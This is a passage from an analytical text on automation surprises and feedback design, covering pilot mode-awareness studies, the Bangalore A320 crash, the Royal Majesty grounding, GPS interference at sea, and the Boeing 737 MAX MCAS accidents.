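Experience helped with some tasks. After entering a new target, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to select a mode that would pursue it, compared with only two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggested that the pilots were treating the machine like a colleague who, given a new altitude, would understand that he should go there. None of the trainees knew what the system would do if they asked for too steep a climb, and neither did five of the experienced pilots, who might have met the problem on a normal flight.

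Some pilots were unaware of these gaps until the study exposed them. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can rely on a few familiar modes and avoid the rest, so ordinary flying may never reveal what they have misunderstood.

Like Layton and colleagues, the researchers picked hard cases, so the results do not show how often pilots would get into trouble on an airline flight. Many of the errors were wrong answers to questions rather than wrong actions. The researchers told the pilots that speed was unimportant, which should have made the tasks easier. The study did not compare the system with an older cockpit or a better display, so the results establish that experienced pilots misunderstood the system but not how much of this came from poor feedback.

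### One mode change near Bangalore

In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. Sarter and Woods used the accident to explain how a pilot can put the aircraft into a mode without realising it.

The A320 had a mode called open descent, in which the engines went to idle, the nose angle controlled the speed, and the automation ignored any altitude limits the crew had programmed along the route. Pilots normally chose this mode deliberately, by selecting a lower altitude and then pulling the altitude knob. But if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target and levelling off, selecting a lower altitude was enough to start it.

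On their account, the sequence near Bangalore began when the aircraft came within that 200-foot band and the system switched to the mode that levels it off. The pilot then selected a lower altitude, probably without realising that the mode change had altered what the knob did. Open descent became active and the engines went to idle. Without thrust, the automation could keep the speed the pilot had selected only by descending too fast.

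The mode annunciations were there to show the change, but pilots don't watch them continuously, because an airliner's behaviour changes slowly for most of a flight. They look when they expect a change, and this pilot probably did not expect one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

The annunciations could have corrected the pilot's misunderstanding, but because of that misunderstanding, he saw no reason to check them. Telling pilots to monitor more carefully does little to solve this problem, because they still need to know when to look.

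Sarter and Woods cited an *Aviation Week* report on data from the crash investigation, and they inferred the pilot's expectations from the events. Their account of his thinking is therefore less certain than their account of how the mode changed.

### More independence with much the same display

Sarter and Woods contrasted these systems with earlier automation, which had few modes and changed them only when an operator instructed it to. Designers could show the active mode in one place on the display, and an operator who made a mistake usually saw the result quickly. The later systems had more modes, which affected one another, and could carry out long sequences of actions unaided. Information about them was spread across several displays, and an error might have no visible effect until much later in the flight.

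This is why greater independence increases the need for feedback. If a machine moves only on command, the pilot has a good idea of what it is doing from his last action. Once it can also change course because it has reached a target or detected a low speed, he can infer less from his own actions, and the displays have to show him the rest.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that surprises are most likely when a machine acts without having just been instructed to, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about its present and future behaviour. Crews generally discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement, for example after it had flown through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays meant to show what the automation was doing.

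Those displays were slow to change. A NASA diagram that the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) published ten years later still listed the mode annunciations as green and white text. Some designs also reduced or removed older cues, such as moving throttles and changes in noise, that had given pilots an idea of what the automation was doing. A pilot may notice a lever moving while he is looking elsewhere, but he has to look at a text label to read it.

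Woods and Sarter wanted displays that would show upcoming changes and make an abnormal pattern visible at a glance. They pointed to the moving map, which shows where the aircraft is heading as well as where it is. No equally clear display existed for climbs and descents, the source of many of the reported surprises, and they admitted that one would be much harder to design.

*Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) later tested whether more advanced automation had removed the problem, using a simulation of a complete flight in an A320. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also appeared to have more opportunities to step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods thought this might be because the aircraft's systems were more independent and more closely linked.

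This fits a prediction from their earlier work. An unaware pilot can get into trouble by doing nothing when the machine can continue for a long time alone, whereas he would have to do something wrong if it acted only on command.

### A vibration on the wrist

If pilots miss mode changes because they are not looking, a signal they can feel should help. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes how Nadine Sarter and her student Aaron Sklar tested this in 1999 with 21 flight instructors in a simulator. When the automation changed something, a third of the instructors got only visual cues, a third got only vibrations from a device like a small pager on the wrist, and the rest got both.

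The instructors with only visual cues noticed 83 percent of the changes, while those in the two groups with the vibration noticed nearly all of them. The vibration groups also reacted about one second faster to most events, and in one case they took about two seconds instead of five.

Sarter adds in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that the advantage was greatest when the pilots were busy managing the automation, and that the vibration did not make them worse at flying or noticing other traffic. The device vibrated on the inner or outer side of the wrist to distinguish two kinds of mode change, which pilots confused in only seven of 168 cases.

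A related experiment used coloured signals that pilots could see from the corner of the eye, including a strip along the bottom of the screens. These worked better than the standard labels, but pilots still missed many changes. A follow-up found that such signals attracted less attention against a moving background of similar colours, which modern cockpit displays usually have.

These experiments are better evidence about feedback than the earlier studies because they varied the signal. They support Norman's view that better feedback can reduce the problem without reducing the automation. But noticing a change is only part of mode awareness. A vibration would have alerted the Bangalore pilot to the change, but he would still have needed to understand what open descent would do near the ground. In the Los Angeles study, many pilots could not have explained the mode even if they had noticed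 it.

The visual group's score may also be higher than it would be on an ordinary flight, because the study asked the instructors to detect mode changes. But the vibration might lose its effect over hundreds of flights, particularly if it went off at every routine change. Pilots in the study sometimes missed it when they were using the arm with the device on it, and Sarter warned that other vibrations in the cockpit could interfere with it.

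Woods and Sarter thought an alarm that sounded whenever the automation was active would give pilots too much information, but like Norman, they also distrusted alarms with a single threshold. They preferred an audible signal that became stronger as the automation approached the limit of what it could handle.

### What the accident record can show

Airlines can reply that highly automated airliners have had fewer fatal accidents per flight than earlier generations. Woods and Sarter themselves accepted that cockpit technology had brought safety benefits, and considered serious accidents of this kind relatively rare.

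The lower accident rate is good evidence against the claim that automation has made airliners more dangerous overall. A misunderstanding that most pilots share, like those seen in the simulator, may still cause very few crashes, because it matters only when the wrong circumstances arise and nobody corrects the error in time.

But this is only a correlation, and engines, warning systems, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Generations of aircraft also differ in the airlines that fly them and the airports they use. Even a perfect comparison would show only the net effect of automation. If automation prevented ten accidents for every one it helped to cause, the accident rate would fall, but better feedback might still prevent the one it helped to cause.

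The accident rate also measures the safety of the automation together with the pilots who make up for its faults. Woods and Sarter found that airlines restricted the use of certain modes and that pilots passed on cautions and workarounds. They attributed the small number of serious consequences partly to this expertise. A low accident rate for automated aircraft with trained crews is therefore weak evidence that the same automation would be safe with less capable supervisors, or with none.

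Airlines must keep paying to maintain that expertise. A training manager told Woods and Sarter, "They're building a system that takes more time than we have for training people." At a conference that the Flight Safety Foundation reported on, an audience member complained that the industry expects crews to handle any malfunction by flying manually, but normally requires them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing. Bainbridge had foreseen this loss of practice.

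Automation surprises continued after the first generation of these cockpits. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) still called them a significant safety concern and described two competing approaches to them. One compares the individual pilot's thinking with a standard for how he should have thought, while the other examines how people and automation together make sense of a situation. The Los Angeles results give some support to both, since the pilots had gaps in their knowledge, but the display also let a failed glideslope go unnoticed by people who were looking straight at it.

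## The cruise ship Royal Majesty: a navigation system that lost its signal and carried on

Some pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator took minutes to notice that they had lost the glideslope signal. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty lost its satellite signal and carried on for 33 hours without anyone noticing. It ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, and 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. (These are nautical miles, of 1,852 metres.)

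The ship was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston when it ran aground. Nobody was injured, and five tugboats pulled the ship free the next day, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. These details come from *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

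### From the antenna to the autopilot

The ship's Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver calculated its position from satellite signals that reached it through an antenna cable. The cable ran unsecured across the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked, and someone had painted over it at least twice. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda on 9 June, the cable began to separate from its connector. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared for good at about 1:12 pm. The NTSB could not establish whether painting, someone stepping on the cable or something else had damaged the connection.

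The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its speed and its heading. Wind and current can push a ship sideways without changing its heading, so errors in the estimate build up. Raytheon designed the receiver in the 1980s, before the satellite network was fully working, so this fallback made sense.

The receiver indicated the change in four ways. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm. The letters "SOL" and "DR" appeared on its small screen and stayed there, meaning that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. A status code in the data it sent to the autopilot changed from valid to invalid. It also closed an electrical switch meant for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually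 sat, so he probably could not hear the chirp or see the letters from his seat.

STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read the status code. The autopilot identified the source of its data by a two-letter label, and Raytheon's receiver sent the label for satellite positions whether it was using satellites or dead reckoning. The industry's data standard had no mode code for dead reckoning. STN Atlas's designers assumed that a receiver without satellites would send blank fields, stop sending, or repeat the same position, and the autopilot would have alerted the crew in each case. But the receiver kept sending new, plausible positions. STN Atlas said it had heard during the ship's construction that another radio system would back up the satellites, but not that the receiver would fall back on dead reckoning.

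The warning about the quality of the position therefore reached the autopilot's input but went no further. The radar map on the main console still showed the ship on its planned route. The autopilot kept the estimated position on that route while the ship itself drifted away from it.

One device on the bridge, an automatic log on the back wall, did record obviously wrong data. It took its course and speed from the receiver, and for the rest of the voyage it recorded a constant speed of 12.7 knots and courses of 197 and 0 degrees, although the ship was heading about 336 degrees. Investigators later used the log to work out when the signal had failed.

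### Half a mile an hour

The ship drifted 17 miles in the 33.2 hours between the final loss of signal and the grounding, an average of 0.51 miles an hour. On the last day it was travelling at about 14 knots, so a sideways drift of that size turned its path by only about two degrees, which nobody on the bridge would feel.

The NTSB estimated that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots towards the west-southwest, almost at right angles to the ship's heading. Over 33.2 hours, that current would have carried the ship 10.6 miles. The wind also pushed directly on the ship's high sides, which may explain much of the remaining 6.4 miles.

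The table assumes a steady drift, so the intermediate figures are approximate.

| Time | Hours since final signal loss | Error | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 1:25 pm | 0.2 | 200 metres | The error reaches the autopilot's alarm limit |
| Midnight | 10.8 | 5.5 miles | The navigator takes over the watch |
| 10 June, 5:00 pm | 27.8 | 14 miles | The chief officer plots an hourly position |
| 7:20 pm | 30.1 | 15 miles | The ship passes a buoy |
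| 8:00 pm | 30.8 | 16 miles | The second officer takes over |
| 10:25 pm | 33.2 | 17 miles | The ship runs aground |

### Checks that shared a source

To catch bad positions, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. If it had compared its estimate with the ship's true position, the alarm would have gone off after about 13 minutes. But the receiver was now using dead reckoning too, with the same compass and speed readings, so the two estimates contained the same error and agreed almost perfectly. A second alarm, for straying from the planned route, also used the receiver's position, so it did not sound either.

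The captain had his officers plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They copied the coordinates from the same receiver that supplied the radar map, so the chart and the map matched. When he visited the bridge, he compared the two, and both showed the ship on course. This is false redundancy, in which several checks look independent but share a source and fail together. Each additional check could make the captain more confident without giving him any new information about where the ship was.

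The ship had a receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system that uses stations on land, which gave the officers an independent check on the GPS. The navigator compared the two at about 12:30 on 9 June and found their positions within a mile of each other, but this was 22 minutes before the first failure. The chief officer testified that he compared them again at 5 and 6 pm the next day, and that the Loran-C position was about a mile southeast of the GPS position. His account is hard to believe, because by then the Loran-C position should have been some 14 miles to the west-southwest of the GPS position. The NTSB found no sign that Loran-C had malfunctioned, and it concluded that the officers had not deliberately cross-checked the two systems. The second officer said he did not use Loran-C to check the GPS.

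The depth sounder was independent too. Officers normally set its alarm to go off when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. On this voyage the alarm was still at the harbour setting of zero, which made it useless. At the normal setting, it might have warned them 40 minutes before the grounding.

### A buoy in the right place

On the evening of 10 June, the chief officer was looking for the BA buoy, which marked the entrance to the shipping lanes for Boston. At about 6:45 pm, a target appeared on the radar when and where he expected it. The ship passed the target at 7:20, but glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. He told the master that he had detected the buoy on radar but did not mention that he had never seen it, and the master did not ask.

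The NTSB thought he had probably detected a different buoy, the AR, which marked a wreck, and that the match was a coincidence. The AR lay 15 miles west-southwest of the BA, and by then the ship was about 15 miles west-southwest of its supposed position, so the AR appeared almost exactly where the BA should have been. The radar was independent of the GPS, but the officer used the GPS to identify what he saw on the radar.

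The second officer took over at 8 pm and soon reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and were not normally visible from the shipping lanes. The officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never found the next buoy, the BB, but twice told the master that he had seen it. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy."

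Fishing crews had noticed the problem. At 8:42, one crew tried to call a "cruise boat" by radio, and agreed with another crew that the ship was in the wrong place. But they said this in Portuguese, and their calls in English gave no hint of danger. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond.

Shortly after 10:10 pm, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and again the second officer took no action. About ten minutes later, the ship swerved unexpectedly and he switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar at the 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

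### Were the officers to blame?

There is a good case that the officers simply failed to follow established practice. The bridge instructions told them to call the master if an expected buoy did not appear, but the second officer reported seeing one when he had not. Visibility was at least 10 miles, and two lookouts were giving him accurate information. The radar would have shown him the island if he had set it back to the 12-mile range. The NTSB criticised his watchkeeping and the chief officer's, and said the officers were in effect "sailing the map display".

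But the ship was already about 16 miles off course when the second officer's watch began, so his conduct helps explain why it ran aground, not how it got so far from its route. All three watch officers copied coordinates from the receiver without noticing the letters that showed the position was only an estimate, although they knew what the letters meant. Because all three made the same mistake, it probably had a common cause.

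The officers' past experience with the system was part of the cause. The ship's structure or nearby buildings had sometimes blocked the satellite signal for a few minutes. The receiver showed SOL and DR then too, but the autopilot's loud alarm usually sounded and the radar map jumped. The officers had learned to rely on these more obvious signs, and neither occurred on this voyage. Company rules required a position check at least every 30 minutes but did not say how to do it or require a comparison with Loran-C. The second officer had learned the system during three weeks of on-the-job training, and the company had not bought the manufacturer's course.

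STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and it suggested automating the supervision next. Somebody would then have to notice when the automatic supervisor failed, a problem Bainbridge had already pointed out with alarms.

The NTSB said the probable causes were the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It added that inadequate international standards for training and equipment had contributed. This explanation is more convincing than blaming the officers alone because it accounts for the long drift as well as the last two hours.

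The technical findings are firmer than those about the officers' thinking. Investigators tested the receiver and could date the failure from the log, but they relied on the officers' testimony for what the officers had noticed and believed. The NTSB took part in a Coast Guard inquiry without the power to question witnesses formally or demand records. It could not rule out alcohol, because the crew gave samples more than a day after the accident.

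Its recommendations included formal training and the use of landmarks and depth readings to check a ship's position. It also recommended that navigation systems compare several independent position receivers and that critical alarms continue until someone silences them. Near Bermuda, Loran-C and GPS positions could normally differ by up to a mile, so an alarm comparing them would have needed a wider limit. With a limit of two miles, it would have revealed the drift within about six hours, assuming that Loran-C kept its normal accuracy.

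### When someone interferes with the signal

Many ships now lose their satellite position because somebody jams the signal with radio noise or spoofs it by broadcasting an imitation that produces a false position. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reported an estimate by the shipping intelligence company Windward that interference had disrupted more than 1,100 ships around the Gulf on 28 February 2026. An expert witness told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming had affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (The National, 2026).

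Spoofing can be harder to detect than the Royal Majesty's failure. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains that jamming first makes a receiver lose the real satellites, and that the receiver then searches again and locks on to the stronger false signals. The Royal Majesty's receiver marked its position as invalid, whereas a spoofed receiver may present a false position as a normal satellite position.

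The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah, in the Red Sea, on 10 May 2025. Three days later, Schuler (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*, reported that the ship-tracking company Windward considered GPS spoofing the likely cause. According to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, another tracking company, Pole Star Global, agreed, but the ship's operator had not publicly confirmed spoofing. Neither company's assessment is an official finding.

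Later accounts were more certain. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* says that false positions disoriented the crew and that the ship eventually ran aground as a result. Faragher blames interference for two groundings and a collision in 2025, while GPS World's *RIN report how GNSS interference harms maritime safety* attributes the link to mainstream media reports.

The tracking data are good evidence that interference affected the MSC Antonia's broadcast position, but they don't show what its officers believed or which other instruments they checked. A sudden jump of hundreds of miles in a ship's apparent position is also easier to recognise as a fault than an error that grows by half a mile an hour. In January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages to the local traffic service. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley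 and Goward, 2026) describes one whose apparent speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. All the affected ships reached port safely, in clear weather. According to a harbour committee's minutes, the likely cause was a GPS test.

An official investigation did find false redundancy on a more modern ship, though the cause was a malfunction, not interference. In May 2022, the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar was passing through the Great Barrier Reef with a pilot on board. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* reports that one of the ship's three GPS units began giving wrong positions, which appeared on the electronic chart, the radars and the ship's tracking signal. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef.

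A traffic operator on shore received automatic grounding warnings when the tracking signal switched to the correct position. According to The Maritime Executive's *Overreliance on GPS Nearly Caused Grounding in Great Barrier Reef*, he mistook the sudden change for a system error and spent 17 minutes trying to fix it with colleagues. Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB (2024), found that the ship therefore did not receive a timely warning. It also found that poor communication on the bridge had weakened the crew's and pilot's grasp of the situation.

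PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* reports that on 1 October 2026 the UK's maritime agency advised mariners to practise finding their position by radar, landmarks, the stars and dead reckoning. Dead reckoning took the Royal Majesty off course, but a navigator who does it by hand knows that the result is an estimate that needs checking.

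## The Boeing 737 MAX: wrong, powerful and unannounced

The Royal Majesty's officers had 33 hours to notice that something was wrong. The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners knew within seconds of take-off, but they had only minutes to find the cause and deal with it. On both aircraft, bad data from a sensor led a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

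### What MCAS was for

Boeing needed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because of the MAX's engines. According to *How the Boeing 737 Max Disaster Looks to a Software Developer*, an opinion piece in IEEE Spectrum, the engBoeing chose had fans 176 centimetres across, compared with 100 on the original 737. The engines would have scraped the ground in the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which made the nose more likely to rise.

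A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) becomes too large. A pilot can feel a stall approaching because he has to pull harder and harder on the control column to raise the nose. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), MCAS was meant to provide that increase in force. It was therefore intended to improve the feedback pilots got from the aircraft.

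MCAS did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The control column moves only the elevators, hinged flaps at the back of the stabiliser. An electric motor tilts the stabiliser itself. Pilots normally trim the aircraft by using switches on the control wheel to run this motor until they no longer need to push or pull on the column. Boeing designed MCAS to act only in unusual manoeuvres, when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

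### From one sensor to the tail

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, and two flight control computers. The computers alternated control of MCAS from flight to flight, and each used only the sensor on its own side. MCAS therefore relied on one sensor at a time, even though the other was working.

When the reading passed a threshold, MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second. On flight 302, its first command lasted nine seconds and moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees, out of a range of about 17. The pilots could stop MCAS at once with their trim switches, but those switches moved the stabiliser more slowly. Judging by the recorded figures, nine seconds of the captain's trimming recovered about 1.9 degrees, or roughly 0.2 degrees a second.

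MCAS reset five seconds after the pilot released the trim switches, and it issued another command if the sensor still gave a high angle of attack. Boeing had assumed that a pilot who started trimming would continue until the aircraft was back in balance. If he corrected only part of the movement, MCAS would still reset, and the aircraft would already be out of balance when the next command came.

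Boeing also removed a protection that 737 pilots were used to. On earlier models, pulling back on the column interrupted any nose-down trim. MCAS needed to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active.

### Lion Air 610

The Lion Air aircraft had the same trouble on the flight before the accident. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), traced it to a newly installed angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the way from Bali to Jakarta, the captain noticed that the aircraft kept trimming the nose down. He turned off the trim motor with two cut-out switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely. Another qualified pilot was riding in the cockpit and could help. But the crew's defect entry was incomplete, and nobody fixed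 the fault.

When flight 610 took off the next morning, the captain's control column was shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer looked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. MCAS started after the crew retracted the flaps, stopped when they extended them again, and resumed when they retracted them a second time. In the last six minutes or so, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept trimming the nose back up, then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed for shorter periods, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

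Neither pilot knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had not described it in the manuals or the training. Euronews (2019) reported that investigators blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

In November 2018, after the accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in an emergency directive that one falsely high reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and told pilots to use the cut-out switches. Ethiopian Airlines added the directive to its flight manual. The crew of flight 302 therefore had a procedure that the crew of flight 610 had not been given for this fault.

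### Five minutes from Addis Ababa

The times below run from the moment the left sensor failed, just after lift-off. The stabiliser figures are positions on the cockpit's trim scale, where one unit is one degree and zero is fully nose-down.

| Time | What the machine did | What the crew saw, heard or felt | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The left sensor's reading jumped, reaching 74.5 degrees | The column shook, and the captain's speed and height read too low | The captain lowered the nose and twice tried to engage the autopilot |
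| 0:39 | The autopilot engaged and later pitched down to gain speed | The climb weakened | The captain ordered the flaps up |
| 1:12 | The autopilot disconnected | A warning sounded | The captain pulled on the column |
| 1:16 | MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 | A voice warned "Don't sink", and the captain was pulling with about 90 pounds of force | He trimmed up for two seconds |
| 1:38 | MCAS acted again | The voice repeated its warning | He trimmed up for nine seconds |
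| 1:54 | The trim motor lost power, with the stabiliser at 2.3 | The column still needed a heavy pull | The crew had used the cut-out switches, and both pilots now pulled |
| 2:37 | The speed passed the 340-knot limit | A clacker warned of overspeed | They called out the speed |
| 3:05 | The trim motor stayed off | The trim wheel was no help | The first officer tried it for a few seconds |
| 4:27 | The trim motor had power again | A warning sounded as the autopilot failed to engage | They made two short trim inputs |
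| 4:37 | MCAS moved the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1.0 | The nose dropped steeply | They pulled on the column |
| 5:00 | The recorders stopped | | |

For more than two minutes, the crew had two contradictory warnings. The shaking column warned that the aircraft was about to stall, while the clacker warned that it was flying too fast. The captain's speed display did not help, because a computer had used the faulty angle-of-attack reading to calculate a minimum safe speed higher than the maximum permitted speed. Red and black stripes marking unsafe speeds ran the whole length of his speed scale. The first officer's speed readings were correct.

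One message did name the part that had failed. Four seconds after the fault, a caution light indicated a problem with anti-icing, which would hardly have seemed urgent on a mild, clear morning. Just over four minutes in, the crew looked into it and read out "left alpha vane", the left angle-of-attack sensor. But the message was about the sensor's heater, not its readings or MCAS.

### A wrong input

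The left sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15, and the left reading had more than doubled in under a second. The computers checked the sensor for electrical faults and for positions it could not physically reach, but they did not reject a value that was possible for the sensor's vane yet absurd for an airliner climbing away from a runway.

Other functions besides MCAS also acted on the bad data. The autopilot took the false minimum speed as its target and lowered the nose to reach it. Another computer detected that the airspeed values from the two sides differed and stopped sending commands to the automatic throttle, without an alert. The only sign was a display label that still read "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". Even a pilot with good mode awareness could easily have missed it, and the engines stayed near take-off thrust.

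### Great authority

A bad reading would have done much less harm if MCAS had been able to move the stabiliser only slightly. With the stabiliser at 2.3 units, the two pilots could hold the aircraft up by pulling together, and they climbed from 1,500 to 6,200 feet above the airfield. They could no longer hold it up after the last command moved the stabiliser by only 1.3 degrees, to 1.0 units. The aircraft was also flying much faster by then than when MCAS first acted.

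Nor did the pilots choose to give MCAS this authority. It became available when they retracted the flaps, an ordinary step after take-off.

### Missing feedback

No light or message indicated that MCAS was active. Pilots could see the large trim wheels beside their knees turn, as they do whenever the electric motor moves the stabiliser, but this cue was easy to misread, much like the turned control wheel in Norman's fuel-leak case. An older function that adjusts the trim at low speed and high thrust also turns the wheels without a command from the pilot, so a 737 pilot would expect to see them move after take-off.

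Boeing had also specified that every MAX would display the warning "AOA DISAGREE" to both pilots if the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. But the software enabled this alert only on planes with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20 percent of airlines had bought. Ethiopian Airlines had not, so its pilots saw no alert even though the sensors differed by up to 59 degrees.

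The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau says Boeing discovered this error in 2017, while *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* gives 2015. Boeing decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and planned to restore it in a software update in 2020. Dekker and Woods add that the FAA did not learn of the problem until after the Lion Air accident.

A working alert might not have saved either flight. Its checklist at the time listed possible errors in speed and height but gave no steps for dealing with them, and it did not mention MCAS. The alert would still have given pilots a reason to distrust the shaking column, and it might have helped Lion Air's mechanics after the earlier flight.

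### Why the cut-out switches were not enough

The first officer of flight 302 suggested the cut-out switches 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, and the crew used them almost immediately. Five seconds later MCAS issued a third command, but the switches kept the stabiliser from moving.

But the switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, and the stabiliser stayed at 2.3 units. The pilots could then move it only by turning the trim wheel by hand. One degree takes about 15 turns, so returning the stabiliser to its position before MCAS acted would have taken about 35 turns.

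The wheel was also very hard to turn. Air pressing on the tail resists the movement, and the pilots added to the load by pulling back on the column, which they had to do to stay in the air. Air loads grow with the square of speed. The crew had selected 238 knots, but the aircraft was flying at 340 when the first officer tried the wheel, so the loads were about twice what they would have been at the selected speed. Easing the column forward would have reduced the load on the wheel, but it would also have let the nose drop when the aircraft was already close to the ground.

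The crew then seem to have switched the motor back on. This restored their electric trim, but it also restored MCAS, since the same switches controlled both. They used the trim only briefly, and MCAS acted five seconds after they stopped. To turn off MCAS, the pilots had to give up the powerful motor and trim with a hand wheel. Dekker and Woods describe this as a lack of any adequate way to redirect the automation.

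### Turkish Airlines 1951

Ten years earlier, bad data from one sensor had contributed to the loss of an older 737 without MCAS. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was approaching Amsterdam with 135 people on board. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. At about 1,950 feet, the left one read minus 8 feet.

The automatic throttle used the left altimeter and reduced the engines to idle, as it is meant to do just before touchdown. The autopilot used the right altimeter, which was working, and kept the aircraft on the glideslope. As the speed fell, it could do this only by continuing to raise the nose. Each system responded appropriately to its altimeter's reading, but together they were bringing the aircraft towards a stall.

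The pilots did not immediately see anything odd about idle engines because they had joined the glideslope from above and needed to lose both height and speed. The display correctly showed the mode as "RETARD", but the Dutch Safety Board, which investigated the accident, found that the crew had no information linking a failed left altimeter to the throttle. The crew also failed to notice the falling airspeed, and the board thought they should have abandoned the approach because the aircraft was not properly set up to land.

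The column began to shake at about 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttle levers forward, but the captain then took over, and the automatic throttle, which was still on, pulled them back to idle. By the time the crew applied full thrust, the aircraft had stalled. Nine people died, including all three pilots in the cockpit.

The automatic throttle in the Amsterdam crash was much weaker than MCAS, since the pilots could overcome it with a hand on the levers. They could have solved the problem easily if they had noticed it a minute earlier, so better feedback would probably have helped them more than better means of control. On flight 302 from Addis Ababa, the pilots knew at once that something was pushing the nose down but struggled to undo it. Better means of control would probably have helped them more.

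### Crew error, design error or poor supervision

The Ethiopian investigators gave the probable cause as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a wrong angle-of-attack reading, and described its activation as unrecoverable, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Flightradar24 noted that this was the only probable cause they named, and that the US and French investigators both published separate comments, which is highly unusual.

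The NTSB (2022) published its comments because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of the final report. It agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but wanted the report to add that the crew could have recovered by following available procedures. The French agency BEA, in its *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023), also thought the crew's actions had contributed to the accident. It criticised their attempts to engage the autopilot while the column was shaking, their limited use of electric trim and their failure to reduce thrust. John Lauber, a former NTSB member quoted in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, said that ignoring such factors meant missing important safety lessons.

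The flight data support much of this criticism. The directive told pilots they could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting out the motor. If the captain had held his trim switches for about 11 more seconds, he could have returned the stabiliser to its earlier position, and MCAS could not have acted while he did so. Lower thrust would have kept the speed down and made the trim wheel easier to turn. "Unrecoverable" is therefore too strong a word for the situation when MCAS first acted, though it may well fit the last 20 seconds.

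None of the investigators was a complete outsider. The Ethiopian bureau belonged to the government that owned the airline, the NTSB represented the country where Boeing built the aircraft, and the BEA represented France, where Boeing's main rival, Airbus, is based. The BEA had no obvious reason to protect Boeing, so its agreement with the NTSB about the crew carries some weight.

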